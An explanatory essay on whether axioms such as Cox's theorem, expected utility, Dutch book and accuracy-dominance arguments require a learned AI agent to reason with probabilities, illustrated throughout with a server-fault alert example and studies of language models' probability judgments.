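# Can axioms fix how a learned AI agent should weigh evidence and decide?

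## What does it mean to derive reasoning rules from axioms?

Bayesian decision theory is the standard mathematical account of how an agent should reason and choose under uncertainty. An agent is anything that has beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Probabilities measure how strongly the agent believes things, and the agent revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. It then picks the act with the best average result, weighting each possible result by its probability.

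Over the twentieth century, mathematicians, economists and philosophers showed that these rules follow from short lists of axioms. An axiom here is a basic requirement on belief or choice, stated before choosing any particular rule of reasoning. Transitivity, for example, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. This requirement doesn't mention probabilities or formulas, but accepting a handful of such axioms together leaves only one sort of formula.

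### Credence and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are coherent when they agree with at least one probability distribution. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, this means that no credence is negative, the credences in the listed possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

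Suppose an engineer has a credence of 0.2 that her server is faulty. A monitoring alert fires with probability 0.9 if the server is faulty and 0.3 if it is healthy. The alert fires. Her credence in a fault before the alert is her prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the revision into two steps. She sets her credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

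| Possibility | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alert fires | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.42 = 3/7 |
| Faulty, no alert | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0 |
| Healthy, alert fires | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.24 / 0.42 = 4/7 |
| Healthy, no alert | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 |

Bayes' rule packs the table into one line, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(faulty | alert) = P(alert | faulty) × P(faulty) / P(alert) = (0.9 × 0.2) / 0.42 = 3/7, or about 0.43.

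The server is still more likely healthy than faulty, because it was four times as likely to be healthy before the alert, and healthy servers also set off the alert fairly often.

The same calculation is easier in odds, the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false. The prior odds of a fault are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the engineer multiplies 1:4 by 3 and gets 3:4, which is again a probability of 3/7.

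Odds separate the strength of the evidence from the prior plausibility of the hypothesis. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, work through a screening test that detects 99% of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is about 50, which is strong evidence, but only 0.5% of the population has the disease, so a person who tests positive still has odds of only about 1:4 of being ill. Odds also make it easy to combine repeated evidence. A second alert on the engineer's server would take the odds from 3:4 to 9:4, provided that the two alerts are independent given whether the server is faulty. Two alerts from the same miscalibrated sensor would not meet this condition.

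Strictly speaking, Bayes' rule is arithmetic about the credences the engineer holds before the alert. Conditionalization also requires her to adopt 3/7 as her new credence when all she learns is that the alert fired. One can accept the arithmetic and still ask why she should update this way.

### Choice, and theorems that run backwards

To decide what to do, the engineer also needs utilities, numbers that measure how desirable each outcome is. Suppose restarting the server causes a short outage, with utility −10, whether or not it was faulty. Leaving a faulty server running loses data, with utility −40, and leaving a healthy one running has utility 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Before the alert, leaving the server alone has an expected utility of 0.2 × −40 = −8, which is better than the −10 for restarting. After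 the alert, it has an expected utility of 3/7 × −40, or about −17, so she should restart. Restarting is the better choice whenever her credence that the server is faulty is above 0.25.

Decision theorists describe such options as lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a stated probability for each. For example, leaving the server running after the alert is a lottery with a 3/7 chance of lost data and a 4/7 chance of no harm.

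The calculation so far started with credences and utilities and ended with a choice, whereas a representation theorem starts with choices. It is a proof that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if a probability function, a utility function or both can describe it. An observer who knew only which lotteries the engineer preferred could check her preferences against the axioms. If her preferences satisfied them, there would be numbers that describe those preferences. The expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern has this form, while Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from requirements on degrees of belief.

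The wording "can describe" matters because the engineer may never have calculated an expected utility. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) states the conclusion of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a claim about behaviour, that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts "as if" it maximised an expected utility.

When a rule is derived from axioms, anyone who objects to it also has to reject one of the premises. This applies to critics of Bayes' rule and expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* counts this among the benefits of formal work, along with the less welcome discovery that several attractive principles sometimes contradict each other, so one must be given up.

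### Written rules and learned ones

A programmer could write the server calculation in a few lines of code. The program would store 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, multiply, divide and print 3/7. Anyone could check whether it applied Bayes' rule by reading the code.

Most current AI systems have no such code to read. A language model is a neural network, a large web of numerical connections, that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and suit human preferences, which produces the familiar chat assistant. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Levine describes one kind of training behind this ability, in which developers reward the model for correct answers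 to mathematics and coding problems that a machine can check.

Here, a "learned agent" means a neural network whose way of weighing evidence comes from training. Nobody programs Bayes' rule, or any other rule for weighing evidence, into it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such systems on this point with older AI programs, whose programmers wrote down the rules. Whatever procedure the network follows is stored somewhere in billions of connection strengths, and observers have to infer it from the network's outputs and choices.

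That inference is harder than it looks, because a model might reproduce a correct answer from its training text without computing much. If a language model outputs 0.43 for the server problem, it may have computed the posterior, but *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) used exactly these numbers for a medical test on a public web page. Changing the prior to 0.1 and the alert rates to 0.8 and 0.2 would be a better test, since the correct answer is then 4/13, or about 0.31. A reasoning model's written steps also help, because a reader can check each line. But those steps are still outputs, and Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing them down.

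A researcher must also choose how to measure the model's credence, which is known as elicitation. They can ask the model for a number, inspect the probability it gives to the token "yes", or have it choose between restarting the server and leaving it alone. These methods can give different results. If the model outputs 0.43 but recommends leaving the server running, then given the utilities above, either the two answers are conflicting evidence about its credence, or the number is evidence of its credence and the recommendation is evidence of a poor decision rule.

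### Standard, specification, prediction

People who cite the axioms in discussions of AI may be using them as a standard (an agent that violates them is reasoning or choosing badly), a specification (engineers should build agents to satisfy them), or a prediction (capable agents will come to satisfy them, no matter who builds them or how). Philosophers and economists have long separated the theory of how people should choose from the theory of how they do choose. Artificial agents add the question of what to build, and people easily shift from one claim to another when they argue.

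Exact updating can be a good standard for judging an agent's reasoning even when it is impractical to build into the agent. The engineer's problem has only two hypotheses, but a data centre with 50 components, each either faulty or sound, has 2 to the power of 50 possible combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Unless the problem has structure that allows a shortcut, exact updating means revising a credence for every one of them. For this reason, Levine calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. The exact answer may still be worth having in a small case, where someone can compute it and measure the error of a method that needs less computation. Ku and colleagues defend that use of Bayesian models even for systems that only roughly approximate them.

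Levine suggests that competition may over time favour agents that look like utility maximisers, even though nobody designed them that way, because an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay to trade its way around the circle and end up poorer than it began. Even if this is right, it would not make the survivors good agents. A monitoring system that valued only the number of restarts it performed could satisfy every axiom of preference. So could a system with wildly mistaken beliefs, because beliefs can be coherent without being accurate. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails for a fair coin, which is coherent but wrong.

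Specifying that an agent should follow the axioms also doesn't justify predicting that it will. A developer might train a network on a million alert problems with answers from a Bayes program. The axioms would shape the training data, but the network might still learn a shortcut that works for numbers like those in the training set and fails elsewhere. The developer could find this out only by testing the network.

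People often choose in ways that decision theorists deem irrational. The textbook chapter *Overview of Descriptive Decision Theory* says this could mean that people should behave differently or that something is wrong with the theory. Data about people's choices cannot alone settle which conclusion is right. Violating an axiom counts against an agent only if the axiom has independent support, so the disputed axioms need examining before the experiments on AI systems can mean much.

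### From human subjects to language models

Economists' adoption of expected utility as their model of rational choice led researchers to test whether people conformed to its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) dates the first doubts that people did to the middle of the last century, and the main wave of experiments to the mid-1960s onwards. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky became the best-known contributors, with evidence that people violate the axioms systematically.

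Axioms suit this work because they allow a test from outside. The neuroscientist David Marr, whose example Ku and colleagues retell, pointed to the cash register: shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, and that expectation corresponds to a law of arithmetic. One can check it without opening the machine. Probability theory offers similar checks on belief, and some of them work even when nobody knows the right answer. For any two events A and B,

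P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Let A be "the server is faulty" and B be "the alert fires". Before the alert, the engineer's credences are 0.2 in A, 0.42 in B, 0.18 in "A and B", and 0.44 in "A or B", so P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. If she had instead assigned 0.25 to "A and B", the sum would be −0.07, and an observer could detect the inconsistency without knowing anything about servers. Psychologists can also try to explain the size and direction of such errors, since different mental procedures would produce different patterns of error.

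Computer scientists studying language models are in a position long familiar to psychologists. Ku and colleagues observe that engineers have built systems they do not understand, and that outsiders often have only behaviour to study because companies keep the weights and training data of many leading models private. Researchers soon began applying psychologists' methods to these models. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave classic experiments to GPT-3, then among the largest language models. In the "Linda problem", the subject reads about an outspoken, politically active woman and judges whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller and an active feminist. GPT-3 chose the second option, as people tend to, although it cannot be more probable than the first. Zhu and Griffiths later tested four models from OpenAI and Meta on the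 identity above and others like it, using questions about weather and politics whose true probabilities nobody knew. The models' answers departed from zero in much the same pattern as people's do.

A model that has read about a famous experiment may give the right answer without reasoning its way there. Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 got the "cab problem" approximately right. The problem concerns a road accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green, and human subjects usually neglect those percentages. When Binz and Schulz then asked for the probability that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%, although the city had no black cabs. Its first answer alone would have looked like competent Bayesian reasoning.

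A method designed for people may also build in assumptions about people. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, accept experiments that relate inputs to outputs under controlled conditions. They object to personality questionnaires, which assume that the model shares the mental structure the questionnaire was built around. Axiom tests mostly avoid this problem, because the identity for A and B holds for any coherent set of credences, human or not. The tests do assume that the numbers a model outputs are its credences, which may be false if the elicitation procedure is bad.

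Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence (what a system is able to do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). The distinction also applies to language models. Ku and colleagues report that models choosing between gambles were almost completely rational, as measured by expected value, when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without the written steps, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

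## Do requirements of common sense force degrees of belief to be probabilities?

The engineer's credence of 0.2 that her server is faulty concerns one server on one occasion. Many statisticians reserve the word "probability" for the frequency of an outcome over many repetitions. On that view, it isn't obvious why a degree of belief in a single fact should obey the same rules as frequencies. In 1946 Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, published an argument that it must. He derived the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning with incomplete information, none of which involves frequencies or bets. The argument works, but only with a further premise that many of Cox's readers overlooked and that is harder to defend as common sense than the others.

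### Cox's premises and Jaynes's robot

To avoid assuming the conclusion, call the number that an agent attaches to a proposition its plausibility, and write pl(A | B) for the plausibility of A given B. A higher number means more plausible, and nothing else about the scale is fixed yet. The premises are:

- **Single number.** The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is one real number.
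- **Conjunction.** The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B.
- **Negation.** The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A.
- **Agreement.** If an agent can reach a conclusion by two routes, both routes give the same plausibility.

Cox (1961), in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, supported the conjunction premise with the example of the traveller Sir John Maundeville, who claimed that people could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. To believe him, a reader must find three claims plausible, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true: that he wrote from memory and not from fancy, that his memory was sound, and that he or his informants really saw the Ark. For negation, Cox pointed out that any argument for a conclusion is also an argument against its contradictory.

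The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned the premises into design rules for an imaginary robot. In *Probability theory*, Jaynes (2003) called these rules "desiderata", properties one would want the robot to have, so they are a specification in the sense of the previous section. He also required the robot to use all the relevant information it has and to assign the same plausibilities in any two problems where it knows the same things.

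### From the premises to the product and sum rules

Let F be the unknown rule for conjunctions, so that pl(A and B) = F(pl(A | B), pl(B)). Now take three propositions, and let x = pl(A | B and C), y = pl(B | C) and z = pl(C). The agent can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways. It can combine B with C first, which gives F(y, z), and then bring in A, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). Or it can combine A with B first, given C, and then bring in C, which gives F(F(x, y), z). By the agreement premise,

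F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

This is the associativity equation. Multiplication satisfies it, and so do many other rules, but they turn out to be multiplication on a different scale. The mathematician János Aczél proved that if F is continuous and strictly increasing, and the equation holds for all values in an interval, then some increasing function g turns F into addition: g(F(x, y)) = g(x) + g(y). Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, so the agent can rescale each plausibility x to w(x) = exp(g(x)) and obtain the product rule:

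w(A and B) = w(A | B) × w(B).

On this scale certainty has the value 1, because adding a known truth to a proposition changes nothing, and impossibility has the value 0.

The negation premise supplies a second unknown rule, S, with w(not A) = S(w(A)). Since "not not A" is just A, applying S twice must return the original number. That alone leaves too much freedom, because S(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x) passes the test as well as S(x) = 1 − x does. The agreement premise has to be used again, this time on "B and not A". Let y be the value of B and x the value of "A and B". The product rule gives one answer directly, y × S(x/y). The other route starts from "not both A and B", which has the value S(x), and then asks how plausible B is given that. Setting the two answers equal gives

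y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

With x = 0.2 and y = 0.5, the rule (1 − x)/(1 + x) gives about 0.214 by one route and 0.222 by the other, so it fails. Cox showed that the rules that pass all have the form x^r + S(x)^r = 1 for some positive number r. Raising every value to the power r preserves the product rule and gives the sum rule, p(not A) = 1 − p(A). Bayes' rule also follows, because "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", so the product rule must give both the same value.

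By Cox's theorem, the plausibilities of an agent that meets the premises match probabilities "up to rescaling". An increasing function converts every plausibility into a probability and keeps the propositions in the same order of plausibility. Cox compared this with describing the steepness of a staircase as either an angle or a ratio of rise to width. On a scale where conjunction is multiplication, the only remaining choice is the exponent r, which is why *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) calls probability unique "up to a constant exponent".

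Because of this freedom, an agent that reports the square of each probability still satisfies all of Cox's premises. Where the engineer gives 0.2 to a faulty server and 0.8 to a healthy one, the agent gives 0.04 and 0.64. These add up to 0.68, so its credences are incoherent by the definition in the previous section, but taking square roots would recover a probability function. Cox's argument therefore gives no reason to prefer the usual scale, and finding that an agent's credences don't add up to 1 does not show that it breaks one of his premises.

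### Halpern's counterexample

Aczél's result requires the associativity equation to hold for all values in an interval. The argument from three propositions establishes it only for values that occur together as the plausibilities of some A given B and C, of B given C, and of C. The four possibilities in the engineer's table allow only 80 distinct questions of the form "how plausible is this, given that?", and 30 of those have the answer "certain" or "impossible". The premises don't constrain F between the few values that remain.

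Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used this gap to construct plausibilities over a finite set of possibilities that satisfy both the conjunction and the negation premise but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern, 1999) explains that his rules look ordinary. Negation is 1 − x, and the rule for conjunction is smooth and strictly increasing, gives 0 when either input is 0, and leaves x unchanged when the other input is 1. The equation holds for every combination of plausibilities that arises in his finite set, but no rule that fits those plausibilities satisfies it everywhere.

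The mathematician Jeff Paris had already published a proof in 1994 with a premise that rules such cases out. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, the agent must have propositions whose plausibilities x, y and z come as close to those numbers as one likes. Mathematicians call such a set of values dense, and since F is continuous, an equation that holds on a dense set holds everywhere. But a finite set of propositions cannot supply a dense set of values. As Terenin and Draper point out in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), the theorem with this premise therefore does not cover a roll of two dice.

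After Paul Snow objected, Halpern conceded that Cox's 1946 article does assume the associativity equation for all values, but he thought this made matters worse. Any sufficiently smooth rule that is associative everywhere becomes multiplication when its values are rescaled, whether or not the rule concerns belief, so assuming associativity comes close to assuming the product rule.

Later authors have tried to justify the density assumption. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, argues that Halpern's finite count leaves out the agent's background information. Suppose an agent knows only that a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller relative to its width, so even one proposition can take a continuum of values as the background information varies.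 Van Horn also argues that a logic of plausible reasoning should work for any subject matter, as ordinary logic does, because it would be of little use if it had to change with every new problem. His version doesn't need every real number, since the fractions between 0 and 1 are also dense. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a related uniqueness theorem in which all the probabilities are fractions.

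Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repetition. If an agent can reason about one roll of the dice, they argue, it should be able to reason by the same rules about two unrelated rolls, or twenty. Placing A, B and C in separate repetitions lets their plausibilities vary independently, so the associativity equation must hold even for combinations that could not arise in a single roll. As an uncertain event is repeated, the plausibility that it happens every time approaches zero. The proof uses this to extend the equation to the whole interval, so the theorem covers dice. Terenin and Draper openly describe their axiom as more powerful than density, because it forces finite problems to behave like infinite ones.

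### Is density reasonable for a finite agent?

Density is false as a description of any physical machine's actual beliefs, because a computer has finitely many states and can't hold infinitely many different plausibilities. Rounding alone can also make it break the agreement premise. Suppose an agent multiplies correctly but rounds each result to one decimal place, and x, y and z are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. If it combines x and y first, it gets 0.36, rounded to 0.4, and multiplying by z gives 0.16, rounded to 0.2. If it combines y and z first, it gets 0.24, rounded to 0.2, and multiplying by x gives 0.12, rounded to 0.1. The exact product is 0.144. A Bayesian can call this agent an approximation to a probabilistic one, but that already treats probability theory as the target.

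Density is easier to defend as a requirement on the rule the agent would apply to cases it hasn't met. Halpern proves that if one can add irrelevant propositions, such as tosses of a fair coin, to a finite problem until the values are dense and all the other premises still hold, then the original plausibilities were probabilities on some scale. His own counterexample therefore can't be made dense in this way without violating one of the other premises.

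Halpern doubts that an agent needs beliefs about events it was never interested in. His doubt seems right for a program that monitors one server with a fixed set of sensors, and there the counterexample stands. The doubt is much weaker for an agent that must handle whatever question comes next, because a rule that works only on a closed list of propositions will eventually be needed for one that isn't on the list. Halpern also objects that every version of the theorem he knew of excludes an agent whose beliefs come in only finitely many grades, and this objection holds for both kinds of agent.

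Accounts of the theorem written for engineers often leave out this dispute. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, bases a robot design on Cox's theorem and calls the theorem's assumptions "very agreeable". The three he lists are real-valued beliefs, consistency, and agreement between different routes to a conclusion. He then infers that any alternative to Bayesian machine learning would violate Cox's axioms. Halpern's example shows that this inference fails without density or a substitute for it.

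### One number or two?

If a single real number represents how plausible the agent finds each proposition, the agent must be able to compare any two propositions, even unrelated ones such as "the server has a fault" and "there is life near another star". This is because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the agent must treat the two propositions as equally plausible or one as more plausible.

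The best-known rival is Dempster–Shafer theory, which gives each proposition a degree of support and lets some belief remain uncommitted. Suppose a technician tells the engineer that the server is faulty, and there is a 0.6 chance that he checked it and a 0.4 chance that he was guessing. On this theory, with no other evidence, she has support of 0.6 for "faulty" and 0 for "healthy". The other 0.4 supports neither, because a guess is not evidence either way. Her belief in a fault is then an interval from 0.6 to 1. Such an agent also rejects the negation premise, because support of 0.6 for a fault is compatible with any support from 0 to 0.4 for its absence. Van Horn observes that the two premises must be accepted or rejected together.

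Shafer argues for this approach on the grounds that a single number represents ignorance badly. Someone who has no idea whether there is life around the star Sirius might divide her belief equally between "life" and "no life", giving life 1/2. If she instead lists "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", equal shares give life 1/3, even though she has learned nothing more about Sirius.

Bayesians reply that the longer list does contain information, an argument Van Horn thinks goes back to Jaynes. A person who writes it down has realised that life there would need a planet, so her knowledge is different and she may well give a different number. This removes the contradiction but doesn't settle which number she should start from. Van Horn acknowledges that Bayesians have proposed many ways to represent ignorance but haven't agreed on one.

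Other critics would represent uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one. They want to distinguish an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls from an urn with an unknown mixture, but a single credence in drawing white would be 1/2 for both. Bayesians answer that a single probability function can still distinguish the urns through its conditional credences. If every mixture is equally likely, then drawing one white ball and putting it back raises the credence in another white from 1/2 to 2/3 for the unknown urn and leaves it at 1/2 for the other. But this calculation assumes a precise credence in each possible mixture, and a critic who sees no basis for a precise credence in white will see none for the mixtures either. Whether an agent may also bet differently on the two urns is a separate dispute about choice.

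Van Horn's remaining argument is that one number is simpler than two and can be used directly to calculate expected utility. These practical advantages are good reasons for an engineer to choose one number, but they don't make using two irrational.

Cox asked for less precision than his theorem suggests. He compared most probabilities to the length of a trail of smoke, which has no exact value, and thought people could often only set limits on them. His example is a candidate who has at least three likelier rivals for a nomination and at best an even chance of winning the election if nominated. The candidate's chance of nomination is below 1/4, so the chance of being elected is below 1/8. This reasoning follows the product and sum rules without using an exact probability for the candidate. One can read its result as the set of all probability functions that respect the stated limits, which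 brings Cox's practice closer to his critics than his premise that a single number represents each degree of belief.

### How much of this is common sense?

The conjunction premise is less controversial, but it also involves a choice. The separate plausibilities of A and B are not enough. For a fair coin, "heads" and "heads" each have plausibility 1/2, and so do "heads" and "tails", but only the first pair can be true together. Van Horn goes through the possible combinations of inputs and finds that arguments of this kind rule out all but four. He admits that nothing compels the choice of Cox's version over the other three, which only add further inputs to the same two. He prefers it because it is the simplest, and he quotes Jaynes's explanation that a robot which considers B first needs to think about A only if B is true.

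The requirement that F be strictly increasing matters more. It means that a conjunction becomes more plausible whenever one input does and the other doesn't fall. If F only has to avoid decreasing, the agent may set the plausibility of a conjunction to the lower of its two inputs. That rule satisfies the associativity equation, but no rescaling can turn it into multiplication. The lower of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2, so the rescaled value of 1/2 would have to equal its own square, which is impossible for a number strictly between 0 and 1.

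Cox raises a strong objection to the weakest-link rule, using the example of a bank statement. Every extra sum is another chance to make a mistake, so the final balance of a long statement deserves less confidence than that of a short one. But under the rule, a thousand equally reliable sums would be as trustworthy as one.

 Continuity is also easy to accept, since few people would want a tiny change in the evidence to make a belief jump.

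No comparable example supports density. Paris, whom Terenin and Draper quote, thought that a fully rigorous version of the proof loses "some of the attractiveness of the original". If no rescaling can turn an agent's beliefs into probabilities, the agent must violate at least one premise. But that premise may be density or the requirement of a single number, and violating either is not obviously a mistake in reasoning. A critic who calls such an agent irrational has to show how its beliefs harm it, for example by leading it to accept bets that it is certain to lose.

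## Does avoiding sure loss or needless inaccuracy require probabilities?

Suppose a monitoring program has a credence of 0.2 that a server is faulty and 0.7 that it is not. These sum to 0.9 rather than 1, so they are incoherent, but Cox's theorem alone gives no reason to call this a mistake. Two other arguments try to show that it is. In the betting argument, a gambler can trade with the program and be certain to profit. In the accuracy argument, the program could swap its credences for others that are closer to the truth whether or not the server is faulty.

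### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the server is faulty and nothing otherwise. The betting argument assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.2 in a fault regards $0.20 as a fair price, at which it would either buy or sell the ticket. If its credence in "not faulty" is 0.7, it would likewise trade a ticket on "not faulty" for $0.70. A gambler can then buy both tickets from the agent for $0.90. Exactly one of them will pay $1, so he makes $0.10 whether or not the server is faulty. A set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. If the agent's credences summed to more than 1, the gambler could guarantee a profit by selling it both tickets instead.

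The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned such bets in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the general theorem in 1937. For any finite list of propositions, an agent's credences are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them.

The first half of the theorem is that incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct one for a violation of each rule of probability. If the agent's credence in something certain is below 1, the gambler buys a ticket on it. If a credence is negative, the agent pays him to take the ticket. If A and B can't both be true and the credence in "A or B" is not the sum of the credences in A and in B, he buys whichever is cheaper, the ticket on "A or B" or the pair of tickets on A and on B, and sells the other.

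The second half, that coherent credences never allow a Dutch book, matters just as much, because if a gambler could exploit everyone, being exploitable would be no reason to change one's credences. If the credences agree with a probability function, then each bet priced by them has an expected profit of zero according to that function, and so does any package of these bets. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected profit, so no such package exists.

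### The largest guaranteed profit

The gambler could make more than $0.10 by buying more tickets, so the raw profit doesn't measure how incoherent the program is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead use the largest profit he can guarantee per dollar of total stake, where the stake on a ticket is the amount it pays. Let a be his stake on "faulty" and b his stake on "not faulty", with a negative number meaning that he sells. His profit is

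0.8a − 0.7b if the server is faulty,

−0.2a + 0.3b if it is not.

He chooses a and b to make the smaller of these as large as possible, keeping the total stake |a| + |b| at or below 1. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve easily. The best choice is a = b = 0.5, which earns 0.05 in both cases.

The same figure measures how far the program's credences are from coherent ones. Any coherent pair has the form q and 1 − q. The nearest such pair is 0.25 and 0.75, which differ from the program's credences by 0.05 each. Changing q would shrink one gap and widen the other.

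The two quantities can be shown to be equal by giving the gambler an opponent, who picks the probability of a fault to make his expected profit as low as possible. If she picks after seeing his stakes, she puts all the probability on the case that is worse for him, so his expected profit is his guaranteed profit. If she picks first, his expected profit on each dollar staked is the gap between her probability and the program's price. He puts his whole dollar on the ticket with the largest gap, buying it if it is too cheap and selling it if it is too expensive. Knowing this, she picks the probabilities that make the largest gap as small as possible, which are the nearest coherent credences. His expected profit is linear in his stakes and in her probabilities, so by the minimax theorem the order of play makes no difference. The largest guaranteed profit therefore equals the smallest possible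 value of the largest gap.

The calculation doesn't require anyone to find out whether the server is faulty, but its result depends on which propositions are on the list. A credence of 0.2 in "faulty" is coherent by itself, and the problem appears only when the 0.7 is included. Adding propositions can raise the profit but never lower it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the time needed to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of events and possibilities. That helps with short lists, but not with cases like the 50-component data centre, where the number of possibilities is itself enormous.

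### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

Critics accept the theorem but dispute the step from "a gambler could profit" to "these credences are irrational". The program can refuse to bet, and a gambler might take the wrong side. If he sold the program both tickets for $0.90 in total, the program would be certain to gain $0.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to make incoherence as much an opportunity as a danger. He answers that a rational agent accepts bets that are better than fair as well as fair ones. An agent with coherent credences would therefore also pay $0.90 for a package that is sure to return $1, so only the sure losses are unique to incoherence.

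Brian Skyrms and others avoid both problems by treating the gambler as a dramatic device for illustrating an inconsistency in the program's valuations, a reading they trace to Ramsey. Holding both tickets is the same as holding $1, but the program values them at $0.90 when it prices them separately and at $1 when it prices them as a pair. In Ramsey's words, such an agent's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The program still has both valuations if it refuses to bet or never meets a gambler.

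This reply still assumes that the value of a package is the sum of the values of its parts. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus home might accept either of two $2 bets but sensibly refuse to take both. Defenders can specify the payoffs in utility instead of money, so that missing the bus is already counted. But they then have to assume that utilities add up across bets and that a rational agent values bets by expected utility, which is a substantial theory of choice that needs its own defence.

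A credence may also differ from a fair price. Suppose a student knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction but has no idea which. A credence of 1/2 in the formula seems reasonable. But she knows that $0.50 can't be the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is true, because at that price either the buyer or the seller is logically certain to lose.

The usual calculation of a fair price assumes that a credence of 0.2 in a proposition comes with a weight of 0.8 against it. The philosopher Brian Hedden calls this assumption Negation Coherence. A ticket on "faulty" bought for $0.20 gains $0.80 if the server is faulty and loses $0.20 if it isn't. These average to zero if the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, but the program's credence in "not faulty" is 0.7. If it uses 0.7 to weight the loss, the gain and loss balance at a price of 2/9, or about $0.22. The balancing price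 for the other ticket is 7/9, or about $0.78, so the two prices sum to exactly $1 and the Dutch book disappears. The Dutch book argument therefore has to assume Negation Coherence, which is part of what it was meant to establish.

Some philosophers have tried to make the sure-loss argument without relying on actual betting. David Christensen argues that a credence of 0.2 "sanctions" $0.20 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1, even for someone who would never trade, and that credences are defective if they sanction prices that can't all be fair. He first argues this for "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, and then extends it to everyone because he thinks the fault lies in the beliefs. But the fault may lie in the combination of those beliefs with simple agents' preferences, and then the conclusion doesn't extend to agents who want other things.

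The betting argument is therefore most convincing for an agent whose credences set the prices at which it trades, such as a trading program. A language model that only outputs forecasts isn't betting, although a person who traded at its figures would be exposed to the sure loss.

### Accuracy dominance

The second argument scores credences by their distance from the truth, without using bets. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the credences and these values, so a lower score means greater accuracy.

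| Credences in "faulty" and "not faulty" | Score if faulty | Score if not faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.8² + 0.7² = 1.13 | 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 | 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 |

The credences 0.25 and 0.75 score better than the program's in both cases. One set of credences dominates another when it scores better in every possible case.

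We can see why by plotting each pair of credences as a point, with "faulty" on the horizontal axis and "not faulty" on the vertical. The truth is at (1, 0) if the server is faulty and at (0, 1) if it isn't, and the coherent pairs form the straight line between those points. The program's pair, (0.2, 0.7), lies just off the line. The closest point on the line is (0.25, 0.75), and the path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to (0.25, 0.75) therefore reduces the squared distance to either end of the line by the squared length of the path, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. This is the improvement in both columns of the table.

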